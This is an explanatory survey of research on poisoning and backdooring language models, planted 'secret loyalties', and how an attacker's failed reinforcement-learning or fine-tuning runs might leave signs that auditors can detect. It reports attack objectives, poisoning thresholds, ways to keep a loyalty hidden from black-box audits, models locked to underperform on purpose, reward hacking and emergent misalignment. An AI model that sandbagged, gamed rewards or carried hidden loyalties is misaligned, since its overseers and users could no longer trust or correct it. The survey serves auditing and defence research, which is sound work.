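# How attackers' own training failures can reveal behaviour planted in AI models

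## Why an attacker also has to solve a training problem

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets its behaviour from training rather than from a written list of rules. A developer chooses examples, scores and other signals, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its outputs) until the model does better on those signals. The trained model may do well on them and still not behave as the developer intended.

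An attacker is a person or organisation that covertly trains a behaviour into a model against the wishes of its owner or users. The attacker usually has to go through the same training procedure and runs the same risk of failure. An attempt that goes partly wrong may leave measurable side effects that the attacker did not want. An auditor who understands how such attempts fail might be able to look for these side effects without knowing what the attacker planted.

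### How training shapes a model

Language models first learn to predict text from very large collections of it, a stage called pretraining. Later stages shape how the model responds to people. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. A company that wants a customer-service assistant might use a few thousand well-handled complaints. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A coding model might get a point each time its program passes a set of tests.

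People cannot grade every answer in a long RL run, so the reward function has to be automatic. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* notes that such functions are often imperfect proxies for a human expert's grade. For qualities that no simple test captures, such as politeness, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict which answers people prefer.

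Either kind of reward can go wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In one of its examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. In another, human evaluators judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

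When the objective is a reward, this is usually called reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people also use the term when a model cheats on a task that a user sets in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code should pass. That can happen without any fault in the training reward. The first meaning, which the Lego block illustrates, is the one that matters for attacks, because an attacker's difficulty lies in the training signal.

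Misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a behaviour that fits the training examples but is broader than, or different from, the one intended. In a well-known case, researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand end anyway. The researchers had correctly rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

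### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

Poisoning means tampering with training data, feedback or rewards to change what a model learns. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case from 2025. A security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails.

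A backdoor is a hidden behaviour (the payload) that appears only when a certain input or situation (the trigger) is present. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in RL agents, lists a coloured patch in an image, a red sports car in a video and a fixed sequence in a text as typical triggers. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives an example in which a language model inserts vulnerable code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. Planting a backdoor this simple can take very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough when pretraining models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however large the dataset.

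In Kwon's example, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the payload. With a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation (the principal), the attacker specifies only a general goal. The model then has to represent who the principal is, what would help them, and whether acting now risks discovery. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* compares these attacks by how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model selects its actions. Researchers have built narrow versions, but it is not known whether current methods can produce broad ones. Kwon expects broad versions to need considerably more poisoned data.

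Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Almost any kind of damage can satisfy a saboteur, but an attacker who wants subversion needs training to produce a specific behaviour.

### What the attacker has to get right

Successful subversion has to meet four conditions at the same time:

- The payload appears when the attacker wants it.
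- It stays absent otherwise, including when a curious user or an auditor comes close to the trigger.
- The model keeps its ordinary abilities, because owners notice when a model gets worse.
- The behaviour survives whatever training comes afterwards.

Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, illustrates the last condition with a year-long training run. An attacker who plants a loyalty in month nine still faces three months of legitimate training that may erode it. Waiting until the end only partly avoids this problem, because companies keep updating their models after release. Planted behaviour can survive later training, though. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, planting the backdoor lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and a later round of benign RL restored the performance without removing the backdoor.

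The first three conditions fit into a single training objective. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) builds an attack on RL agents around this double aim: the agent that trains best both solves its ordinary task and meets the attacker's goal. For a language model, a simple version of the quantity that the attacker tries to make large is

J = (mean of R(x, y) over triggered inputs) − λ × (mean of KL(P₀ ‖ P) over clean inputs)

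Here x is an input, y is the model's response, and R is a score for how well the response delivers the payload. P₀ stands for the output probabilities of the base model, which the attacker started from, and P for those of the model in training. λ sets the weight of the penalty for change on clean inputs, which is measured by KL divergence. At each point in a response, the KL divergence is the sum of P₀(v) × ln(P₀(v)/P(v)) over every possible next token v (a word or piece of a word). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

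Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained something close to this in order to study it. They used three sizes of the openly available model Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The payload was to encourage a user towards extreme harmful acts that would favour a particular politician, and the trigger was evidence that the user already held extreme views useful to that end. They used supervised examples instead of the reward R, and a KL penalty on ordinary conversations to keep the rest of the behaviour steady. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the new test conversations where it should have. Average KL divergence on ordinary conversations stayed below 0.006 nats, which is tiny.

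The objective J covers only the triggered inputs and the clean inputs that the attacker happened to sample. The most obvious gap is inputs that resemble the trigger without containing it. Lamerton and Roger's main training set included these near misses, such as the right kind of user with the wrong politician, paired with refusals. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without them. That model delivered the payload in 19% of conversations about other politicians and 22% of conversations that lacked the activating evidence, compared with 0% and 1.5% for the matching model that had seen the refusals. The misfires about other politicians clustered on figures politically similar to the intended one, as though the model had learned loyalty to a type of politician. Yet the penalty was barely higher for this model, whose average KL divergence on ordinary conversations was 0.0052 nats, compared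 with 0.0043 for the more selective one.

Averaging can also hide a large change at a few positions. A mean of 0.005 nats could describe a model that differs very slightly from the base model everywhere, or one that is unchanged at 999 token positions in a thousand and differs by 5 nats at the remaining one. If the base model was almost certain of its next token there, a shift of 5 nats leaves that token with a probability below 1%.

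Neither collection covers some settings, such as an unusual language or a long task with software tools. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* raised the case of a model that learns to favour a foreign government in chats with users who say they want to help that government. It is uncertain whether the model would act on the same loyalty while writing code for a military drone programme. The behaviour might fail to carry over, or it might spread too far, since narrow training sometimes produces broad misbehaviour. Even on triggered inputs, J rewards whatever scores well on R, so an attacker is as exposed to specification gaming as the designers of the Lego task were. The attacker can add terms to close particular gaps, as the refusals did, but only gaps they have thought of.

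### How hard alignment works against deliberate insertion

In AI safety, a schemer is a model that conceals its real aims while pursuing them. Those aims could emerge by accident in training or come from an attacker. A 2026 post, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, argues that an attacker succeeds only by inserting one specific goal, such as loyalty to a particular person. This requires solving a version of the alignment problem, the problem of giving a model the aims its trainer intends, and being confident that the solution worked. If alignment is very hard in general, that difficulty would therefore prevent deliberate insertion more than accidental scheming.

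When training is less reliable, attackers succeed less often and honest developers have more accidents. As a toy example, suppose that training produces the intended goal with probability p for both groups, and that every miss produces some harmful goal. At p = 0.9, attackers succeed in 90% of their attempts and honest developers have accidents in 10% of theirs. At p = 0.1, attackers succeed in 10% and honest developers have accidents in 90%. Neither assumption is realistic (many misses are harmless quirks), but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

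It also follows that the game between attacker and defender is not zero-sum, because both can lose. The defender loses if the model has any hidden harmful aim, whereas the attacker needs it to have a particular one. The post describes an attacker who believes that AI systems are secretly loyal to them, hands the systems power, and then finds that they had a different hidden goal. The post credits Lukas Finnveden with the corollary that defences against secret loyalties may also reduce the risk of AI takeover, because an attacker who is deterred never hands over power.

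How reassuring this is depends on how much risk attackers will accept. According to a guess in the post, many attackers would tolerate a 90% chance of AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. If so, the difficulty of training would lower the success rate of attacks without much reducing the number of attempts. Auditors would then have more botched models to find.

The argument is also stronger for some attacks than for others. Its premise looks reasonable for broad goals, which honest developers still struggle to instil. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests, speculatively, that today's models tend to try to look as if they have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload is much easier to train. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a backdoor of this kind reached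 roughly 100% activation with fewer than a thousand samples, while the loyalty took longer and levelled off near 70%. Banerjee's objection that misgeneralisation has not stopped the attempts published so far applies to attacks closer to this narrow kind.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Alignment is hard for attackers too, which supports the claim that they often fail. Concluding that auditors can catch them requires two further claims, that these failures are visible and that a visible failure identifies tampering, and each needs its own evidence.

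An attacker's training can fail often without an auditor noticing. Lamerton and Roger's models did not show the loyalty in about 30% of the conversations where it should have appeared. That is a substantial shortfall for the attacker, but an auditor reading those conversations would see a model behaving properly. A payload that appears in the wrong place does produce odd output, but an auditor has to test that place to see it. An auditor who never asked about politics would have missed the 19% error rate of the model that fired for other politicians.

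Odd behaviour also does not show that anyone planted it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This looks like loyalty to a principal, but according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The post on schemer motivations concedes that accidental loyalties, if common, would make deliberate ones easier to hide. It describes an ordinary-looking loyalty as a reason to investigate the model further, and one that seems optimised for concealment as much more incriminating.

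Tampering can also be discovered even when the attacker's training works as intended. An outsider has to get into the development process somewhere, and may leave evidence there in access logs, saved data or the history of code changes.

### What an auditor may have to work with

Auditors have the least access when they can see only a model's outputs. A customer using a company's online service, for example, can send prompts, read the answers and perhaps see the model's output probabilities. Testing a model this way, called black-box auditing, can reveal a payload that appears in the wrong place or a loss of ability, but only on inputs that the auditor tries.

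An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This is called white-box auditing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it, including the user *PNAct* describes, who outsources training or takes a ready-made model from a third-party platform. An auditor who also has the base model's weights can measure the KL divergence in the attacker's own objective, including on inputs the attacker never sampled. However, a base model is not always available, and one that an attacker has already poisoned is a poor basis for comparison.

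Training records are the most direct evidence. The post on schemer motivations cites an earlier auditing exercise in which investigators identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had implanted it. Usually only the developer could hold such records, and it may not have kept them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of security at AI companies. At the best level, the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the trained model, and makes sure that nobody swaps the model after the audit. At the middle level, it audits the model and prevents swapping but has no tamper-proof record. At the worst level, it only audits the model, so customers may be using a different model from the one audited. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at the worst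 level.

Detection depends on what auditors already suspect as well as what they can access. Lamerton and Roger gave black-box auditors five levels of information, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to full knowledge of the principal and the activating condition. Across five sets of fixed prompting techniques, auditors who did not know the principal detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what activated it. When they knew the principal but not the activating condition, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17% of 30 responses.

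## How planting a behaviour by reinforcement learning goes wrong

An attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning writes the replies the model should imitate. With reinforcement learning, the attacker loses that control because the model being trained, called the policy, writes the replies itself. The attacker can tamper with the prompts, the scores, or the human judgements behind the scores, but the policy has to produce the payload before any reward can reinforce it.

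Planting a behaviour by reinforcement learning can fail in several ways. The policy may never produce the payload. A reward model may learn the attacker's preference while the policy does not. The policy may settle on an easy output that scores better than the payload, and sometimes its replies shrink to a template, a repeated phrase or nonsense. All of these failures also happen in training without an attacker. There is little direct evidence of them from deliberate poisoning, perhaps because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked.

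### Payloads that never appear

Many recent RL runs on language models use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of replies, often eight or sixteen, and the algorithm turns each reply's reward Rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the payload earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If one reply in eight delivers the payload, its reward is about two and a half standard deviations above the mean, and training pushes strongly towards it. If none of the eight delivers it, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the KL penalty then remains,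 which pulls the policy back towards its reference model, usually the one it started from.

Whether reinforcement learning can plant a behaviour depends heavily on how often the starting model already produces the payload. If it does so once in a hundred replies, about 8% of groups of eight replies will contain an example. If it does so once in a million, a run that samples 100,000 replies has a 90% chance of never containing one.

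Some payloads are common enough that this doesn't matter. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They trained models with rewards from automatic checks of answers to maths, science and coding problems. They left the checker alone and altered only the training data, using 200 poisoned prompts, around 2% of the total. The attack success rate (the share of test inputs on which the model delivered the payload, by the attacker's chosen measure) was between 60% and 76% across five models and three kinds of task. Models trained only on the clean data gave harmful replies to 11% to 26% of the same triggered prompts. Ordinary ability hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.0 on maths with the poison and 64.7 without it.

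This payload suited RL because safety training makes harmful replies rare without removing them. Guo and colleagues found that repeated sampling still produces them, so RL had some to reinforce. They also report that directly instructing the model to produce such replies often strengthened its refusals instead.

A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had much more trouble planting a different behaviour, reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking* describes how the team tried to produce it in order to study ways of monitoring it. The team wrote roughly 750 coding problems whose answer-checking programs contained 26 kinds of exploitable flaw. Each problem also had a secure checker, so a submission that passed the flawed checker but failed the secure one was probably a hack.

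The team mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of the set-up. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In an example run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from weak tests passing honest programs that contained bugs, rather than from hacking.

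Inability seems to be only part of the explanation. The team fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned slowly under RL because it rarely hacks unprompted. A model may therefore be capable of a payload but produce it too rarely to give an attacker much to reinforce, and how often it does so can differ between model families of similar ability.

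The evidence that this problem stops attackers is indirect. It comes from how the algorithm works and from experiments like EleutherAI's, in which nobody was poisoning a model. A reward hack alone does not point to an attacker, because hacks also arise when nobody wants them, as in an Anthropic experiment on coding tasks that Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. If an attempt fails because the payload never appeared, an auditor has little to find in the model, although the poisoned prompts may still be in the training data.

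### Models trained to underperform

The dependence on sampling can also protect a planted behaviour from later training, because RL cannot reinforce an ability that the model never shows during RL. Jang and colleagues studied this by training "locked" models to do badly on chosen tasks while performing normally elsewhere. They then ran a fresh round of RL that rewarded good performance, to see whether the ability came back. This tests whether a planted behaviour survives later training, which is one of the conditions an attacker has to meet.

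The best locks held for hundreds of training steps, but others failed. Instructing the model to underperform, without any training, had no lasting effect. On a test of programming for graphics processors, RL restored the original performance within 100 steps. One of the trained locks also failed on a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge, where accuracy rose from the 25% expected by chance to more than 50%. That lock left the model free to vary its wrong answers, and RL could use that variation to raise accuracy.

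Graded rewards made locking even harder. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is either right or wrong, a program can pass three tests out of six. Several flawed programs for the same problem will usually pass different numbers of tests and so earn different rewards, which gives GRPO a signal to train on. On one coding benchmark, a lightly trained lock failed, while a more heavily trained one held.

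The locks also had side effects. On the coding benchmark, where the researchers checked for them, the model's general knowledge stayed level but its score on school-level maths problems fell. The researchers attributed this to the style of reasoning the model had copied from its training examples. It took "careful design and extensive iteration" to make models that reliably resisted RL, underperformed in a non-trivial way, and behaved normally outside the chosen setting. Supervised training on good answers removed even the strong locks, in about 10 steps on the biology test and about 100 on the coding one.

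This is direct evidence of a deliberately planted behaviour going wrong, but the researchers planted it in their own models. They could therefore test each version and start again, unlike an insider who can interfere with a company's training run only once.

### A corrupted reward model and an unchanged policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's comparisons of pairs of replies, then trains the policy to score well on it. An attacker among the annotators can corrupt the comparisons. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early and detailed test of whether this corruption reaches the reward model and then the policy.

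They used a public dataset of human judgements about which of two replies was less harmful, and trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. To imitate a malicious annotator, they added a trigger word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those prompts, so that the more harmful reply was marked as better. The behaviour they wanted to plant was compliance with any harmful request that contained the trigger. They measured the reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs in which it scored the safer reply higher, so accuracy well below 50% means that it usually scores the more harmful reply higher.

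The results for the 7-billion-parameter models were:

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model accuracy, ordinary prompts | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to about 42%. Planting the backdoor in the policy took ten times as much poisoning, 5% or roughly 2,100 conversations, and the larger model had the same threshold. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed between 4% and 5%, yet the backdoor appeared in the policy only at 5%. Accuracy on a fixed set of replies is evidently a poor guide to what the policy will learn.

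The gap makes sense because the attacker can mislabel only replies that have already been written. During RL the policy writes new replies, which the attacker cannot label, and a policy that starts out mostly harmless produces few harmful replies for the reward model to favour. Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poisoned data makes the reward model more confident in its reversed preference and adds prompts on which the policy can earn a high reward for a harmful reply. Consistent with this, 3% poisoning was enough when they ran RL over the data twice, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

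When the full attack worked, it generalised widely, with the trigger producing harmful replies to prompts and topics absent from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning alone, on the same poisoned data at 5% and 10%, did not produce this general backdoor. In this experiment, RL spread the harmful behaviour beyond the training examples, but it required much more poisoned data.

The 5% figure is specific to its time and set-up. The experiment assumed that developers use the same prompts for both stages and do not check the labels, and it tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. Three years later, Guo and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned prompts. Their rewards came from an automatic checker, so there was no learned reward model that could fail to pass on the attacker's preference.

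This is the best-documented RL failure in deliberate poisoning, but it is hard for an auditor to detect. At 1% poisoning the finished policy behaves normally, and the damage is in the reward model, which companies rarely release. An auditor with access to the reward model would still need to test it with the trigger, because its accuracy on ordinary prompts does not fall.

### Cheap outputs that the reward overrates

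Suppose now that the policy does respond to the reward. What it learns depends on the balance between the reward and the KL penalty that keeps it near a reference model. RL of this kind tries to maximise

(mean reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the penalty in the attacker's objective J, this one covers every training prompt, including the triggered ones. At the best possible policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. That requires r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) to be the same for every reply, where r is the reward. Solving for π gives

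π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side is scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows very quickly with reward when β is small.

Consider a triggered prompt with three possible outcomes. The reply that the attacker intends has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. A degenerate template, perhaps a stock phrase that the reward model happens to love, has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 2. Everything else has a probability of 0.899 and a reward of 0. The formula then gives:

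| β | Intended reply | Template | Everything else | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.001% | 2.00 | 6.9 |

Weakening the penalty helps the attacker at first, but once β falls below about 0.22, the template becomes more likely than the intended reply, although it began a hundred times rarer. No choice of β gives the intended reply more than about 62.5%, so the attacker cannot fix the problem by tuning β and has to repair the reward. The mean reward rises all the way down the table, so someone who watched only that number would think the attack was improving while the payload disappeared. This is reward over-optimisation, in which training pushes so hard on an imperfect reward that the result gets worse by the trainer's real standard.

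The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. A real run samples a limited number of replies, and a template with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight replies. A short run may therefore end before the policy produces the template.

Experiments also show the reference model's influence. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained policies on preferences from a simulated labeller that tends to favour lies a lie detector has missed. The study was about oversight and involved no attacker, but its reward favoured bad behaviour much as a poisoned one would. The final policy's rate of undetected lying depended both on how strongly the reward model favoured such lies and on how often the reference model already told them. The sizes of these two effects did not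 differ significantly in 12 of 14 sets of experiments.

### A poisoned grader

*Insider Training*, a 2025 project by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues at the London research programme LASR Labs, came close to testing whether a policy exploits an attacker's reward in practice. The attacker controlled the grading. The model being trained was a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and the run was officially meant to make its answers shorter. The reward had three parts. A formula rewarded brevity. A grader model scored sentiment towards a target, either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom, from −1 to +1, and gave 0 if the reply did not mention the target. Another grader rewarded coherent text that addressed the prompt.

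The team immediately ran into a sampling problem. It drew 500 prompts from a public collection in which 0.1% of the entries mention turkeys and 2.2% mention the UK. On average, a random draw of that size would contain eleven prompts on the UK and half a prompt on turkeys. A student that never raised the subject would always score 0 for sentiment and so learn nothing about it. The team therefore replaced some of the prompts with ones that invited the subject.

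An attack counted as successful if the model named the target as its favourite animal or country at least 20% of the time, or preferred it in at least 40% of direct comparisons. Before training, the model never named the target and preferred it in about 20% of comparisons. RL succeeded with 25% of the prompts poisoned, whereas supervised fine-tuning needed 75%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers had removed every open reference to the target from the supervised examples. The RL result still shows that a model can learn a hidden preference from a grader alongside a legitimate goal.

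The attack promoting the UK made the model choose the UK in comparisons, but within the 120 training steps tested, the model did not usually name the UK when asked for a favourite country. The attack was also fragile. As a baseline for testing data filters, Draganov and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the prompts and trained again. This should have made little difference, but the UK model's comparison score was 31%, below the threshold for success. They could not rule out that the attack had failed because of randomness in RL training.

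All the attacks also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10 to 15 percentage points. Training for very short answers might cause a similar drop without any poisoning, so the drop is weak evidence about the covert goal.

The team reports no rate of reward hacking, so it is unclear how often the student gamed its graders, and the design offers only hints. The caption to the coherence grader's instructions mentions combating reward hacking, and those instructions reserve the lowest score for repeated words, invalid English and irrelevant text. The UK grader's instructions give no credit for flag emojis or themed hashtags when they are the only sign of sentiment. The team had either seen a student do these things or expected one to. Without such rules, a student could easily have earned reward by adding a flag to every answer, with no real change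 in attitude.

A more direct example comes from Rando and Tramèr's 13-billion-parameter model, which answered some triggered prompts by agreeing to the request and then stopping. When asked for a senator's home address, it replied "Sure, here it is!" and gave no address. Rewarding compliance can mean rewarding the agreement alone, which is of no use to the attacker. Rando and Tramèr list these replies among their poor generations but did not test what caused them, so calling them specification gaming is an inference, though a natural one.

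### Outputs that collapse, and how to score them

Some of the same models gave empty or repetitive replies. At 10% poisoning, models of both sizes answered several harmful questions without the trigger by printing three dots. A 7-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoning answered one triggered question with a list that ended by repeating the same two words. Rando and Tramèr had already tried to prevent this by showing the reward model degenerate replies as bad examples and by adjusting the KL penalty. They picked the examples by hand and do not say how common such replies were.

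A reply of three dots scores well on a measure that checks only for harm, so the average harmlessness score on ordinary prompts, which held steady as the poisoning increased, could not have revealed the problem. Collapse can also be hard to reverse. Once a policy gives nearly the same reply every time, the rewards within a group stop differing and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Jang and colleagues note that PPO, the older algorithm that Rando and Tramèr used, has a similar weakness, because a policy that never varies cannot discover a better reply.

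It is much less clear that poisoning caused the collapse. An unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model from the same experiment answered several unrelated questions with "Sorry, what?", and the models with 1% poisoning kept repeating "Please don't do this." Training hard for harmlessness seems to produce stock replies even without poisoning. To learn anything about tampering, an auditor would have to show that the suspect model is worse than a control model fine-tuned in the same way but without the planted behaviour.

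That comparison needs a number. Hollinsworth and colleagues got one by giving batches of replies to another language model, GPT-4o, as a judge. The judge gave each batch two scores from 0 to 1, with higher meaning worse:

- **Token artifacts:** unusual punctuation, repeated tokens and nonsensical text.
- **Templates:** a fixed structure, or openings and closings that recur from one reply to the next.

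The overall score was the average of the two. Scoring in batches matters because a reply that follows a template looks normal on its own. Nearly all the replies from the smallest model, a Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, began with "Unfortunately", often followed by "I must inform you" and later a "However". Many of these replies were truthful, which suggests the model had found an opening that earned reward whatever came after it.

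That model scored 0.30, and the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.25. Most scores stayed below 0.35. Scores fell steadily with model size in the Llama family and less regularly in the Qwen family. The larger Llama models mainly had formulaic habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information, and token artifacts were rare. The researchers had held the KL divergence near a fixed target partly to avoid reward hacking, so a less careful attacker might get higher scores. The judge agreed with a human on whether replies were truthful in 86% of 50 cases, but the researchers report no such check for the artifact and template scores.

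Simple counts can back up the judge. Jang and colleagues measured how varied the pairs of adjacent words were within a reply, and how much those pairs overlapped between replies to the same prompt. A reply that repeats one two-word phrase a hundred times contains 199 pairs, of which only two are distinct. Low variety within a reply indicates this kind of repetition, and high overlap between replies indicates templates. Very short outputs such as the three dots contain almost no pairs, so an auditor should also record length.

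A planted behaviour does not always move these measures in the expected direction. In the locked coding model, variety within replies went up and overlap between replies went down, so an auditor who looked only for repetition would have rated it healthier than the model it came from.

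## How fine-tuned behaviour spreads beyond its target

An attacker who uses supervised fine-tuning writes the replies but cannot choose the rule the model learns from them. A few thousand examples specify what the model should do on the prompts they contain, but not what it does on other prompts.

### Why many rules fit the same examples

Suppose every example in a dataset pairs a request for Python code with an insecure program. A model could fit these examples by writing insecure code whenever someone asks for Python, by giving bad help of every kind, or by playing an assistant that wishes its users harm. All three produce the same replies to the training prompts, so they have the same training loss (the error that training reduces). This is probably also why the loyalty spread to similar politicians when corrective examples were missing.

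Gradient descent adjusts a model's existing weights in small steps that lower the loss. A pretrained model can already imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, and strengthening one of those imitations lowers the loss on every example at once. Restricting the behaviour to Python requires an extra condition, and leaving that condition out doesn't raise the loss on any example in the dataset.

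Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put a similar idea in Bayesian terms. They treat the model as weighing a broad explanation B, such as a persona (a consistent character that the model can play), against a narrow one N, such as a separate patch for each question. The examples shift the odds between the two:

ln(odds of B against N, after) = ln(odds of B against N, before) + Σ ln(P(example | B) / P(example | N))

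A persona can start as a very unlikely explanation and still become the most likely one, because it accounts for many different answers at once. If the odds against it start at a million to one and each example is ten times as likely with the persona as without it, the odds are even after six examples and a hundred to one in its favour after eight.

Those odds are invented, but Berczi and colleagues did observe a sharp transition. They put harmless facts from Adolf Hitler's biography into a prompt for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, without training the model. It began to identify as Hitler after five to ten facts, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. They propose that fine-tuning shifts the same odds, but their experiment used only prompts, so it cannot establish this.

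Models do not always learn the broader rule. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cited one section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern of an authority followed by a section number, which seemed more compact than the exact wording. They tested 42 different prefixes and found that the model had learned something narrower.

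### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer Python requests with insecure code. In the training examples, users had not asked for insecure code and the assistant did not warn them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces worse behaviour across many unrelated situations.

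Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second is more informative because it shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. They suggested that a legitimate request gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

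In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that this control was less clean than it had looked. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a language model judge the answers. They then repeated the questions with cues from the training data. Models trained on the teaching dataset were given a note about preparing material for a class, while those trained on ordinary insecure code were told to write the answer as a Python string.

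| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
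| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |

Model choice matters too. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching dataset as GPT-4.1, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue.

These results matter for poisoning because poisoned examples are usually mixed into a much larger quantity of honest data. A model trained on such a mixture can look clean on standard questions but still misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad examples, even loosely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for dangerous fish dishes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

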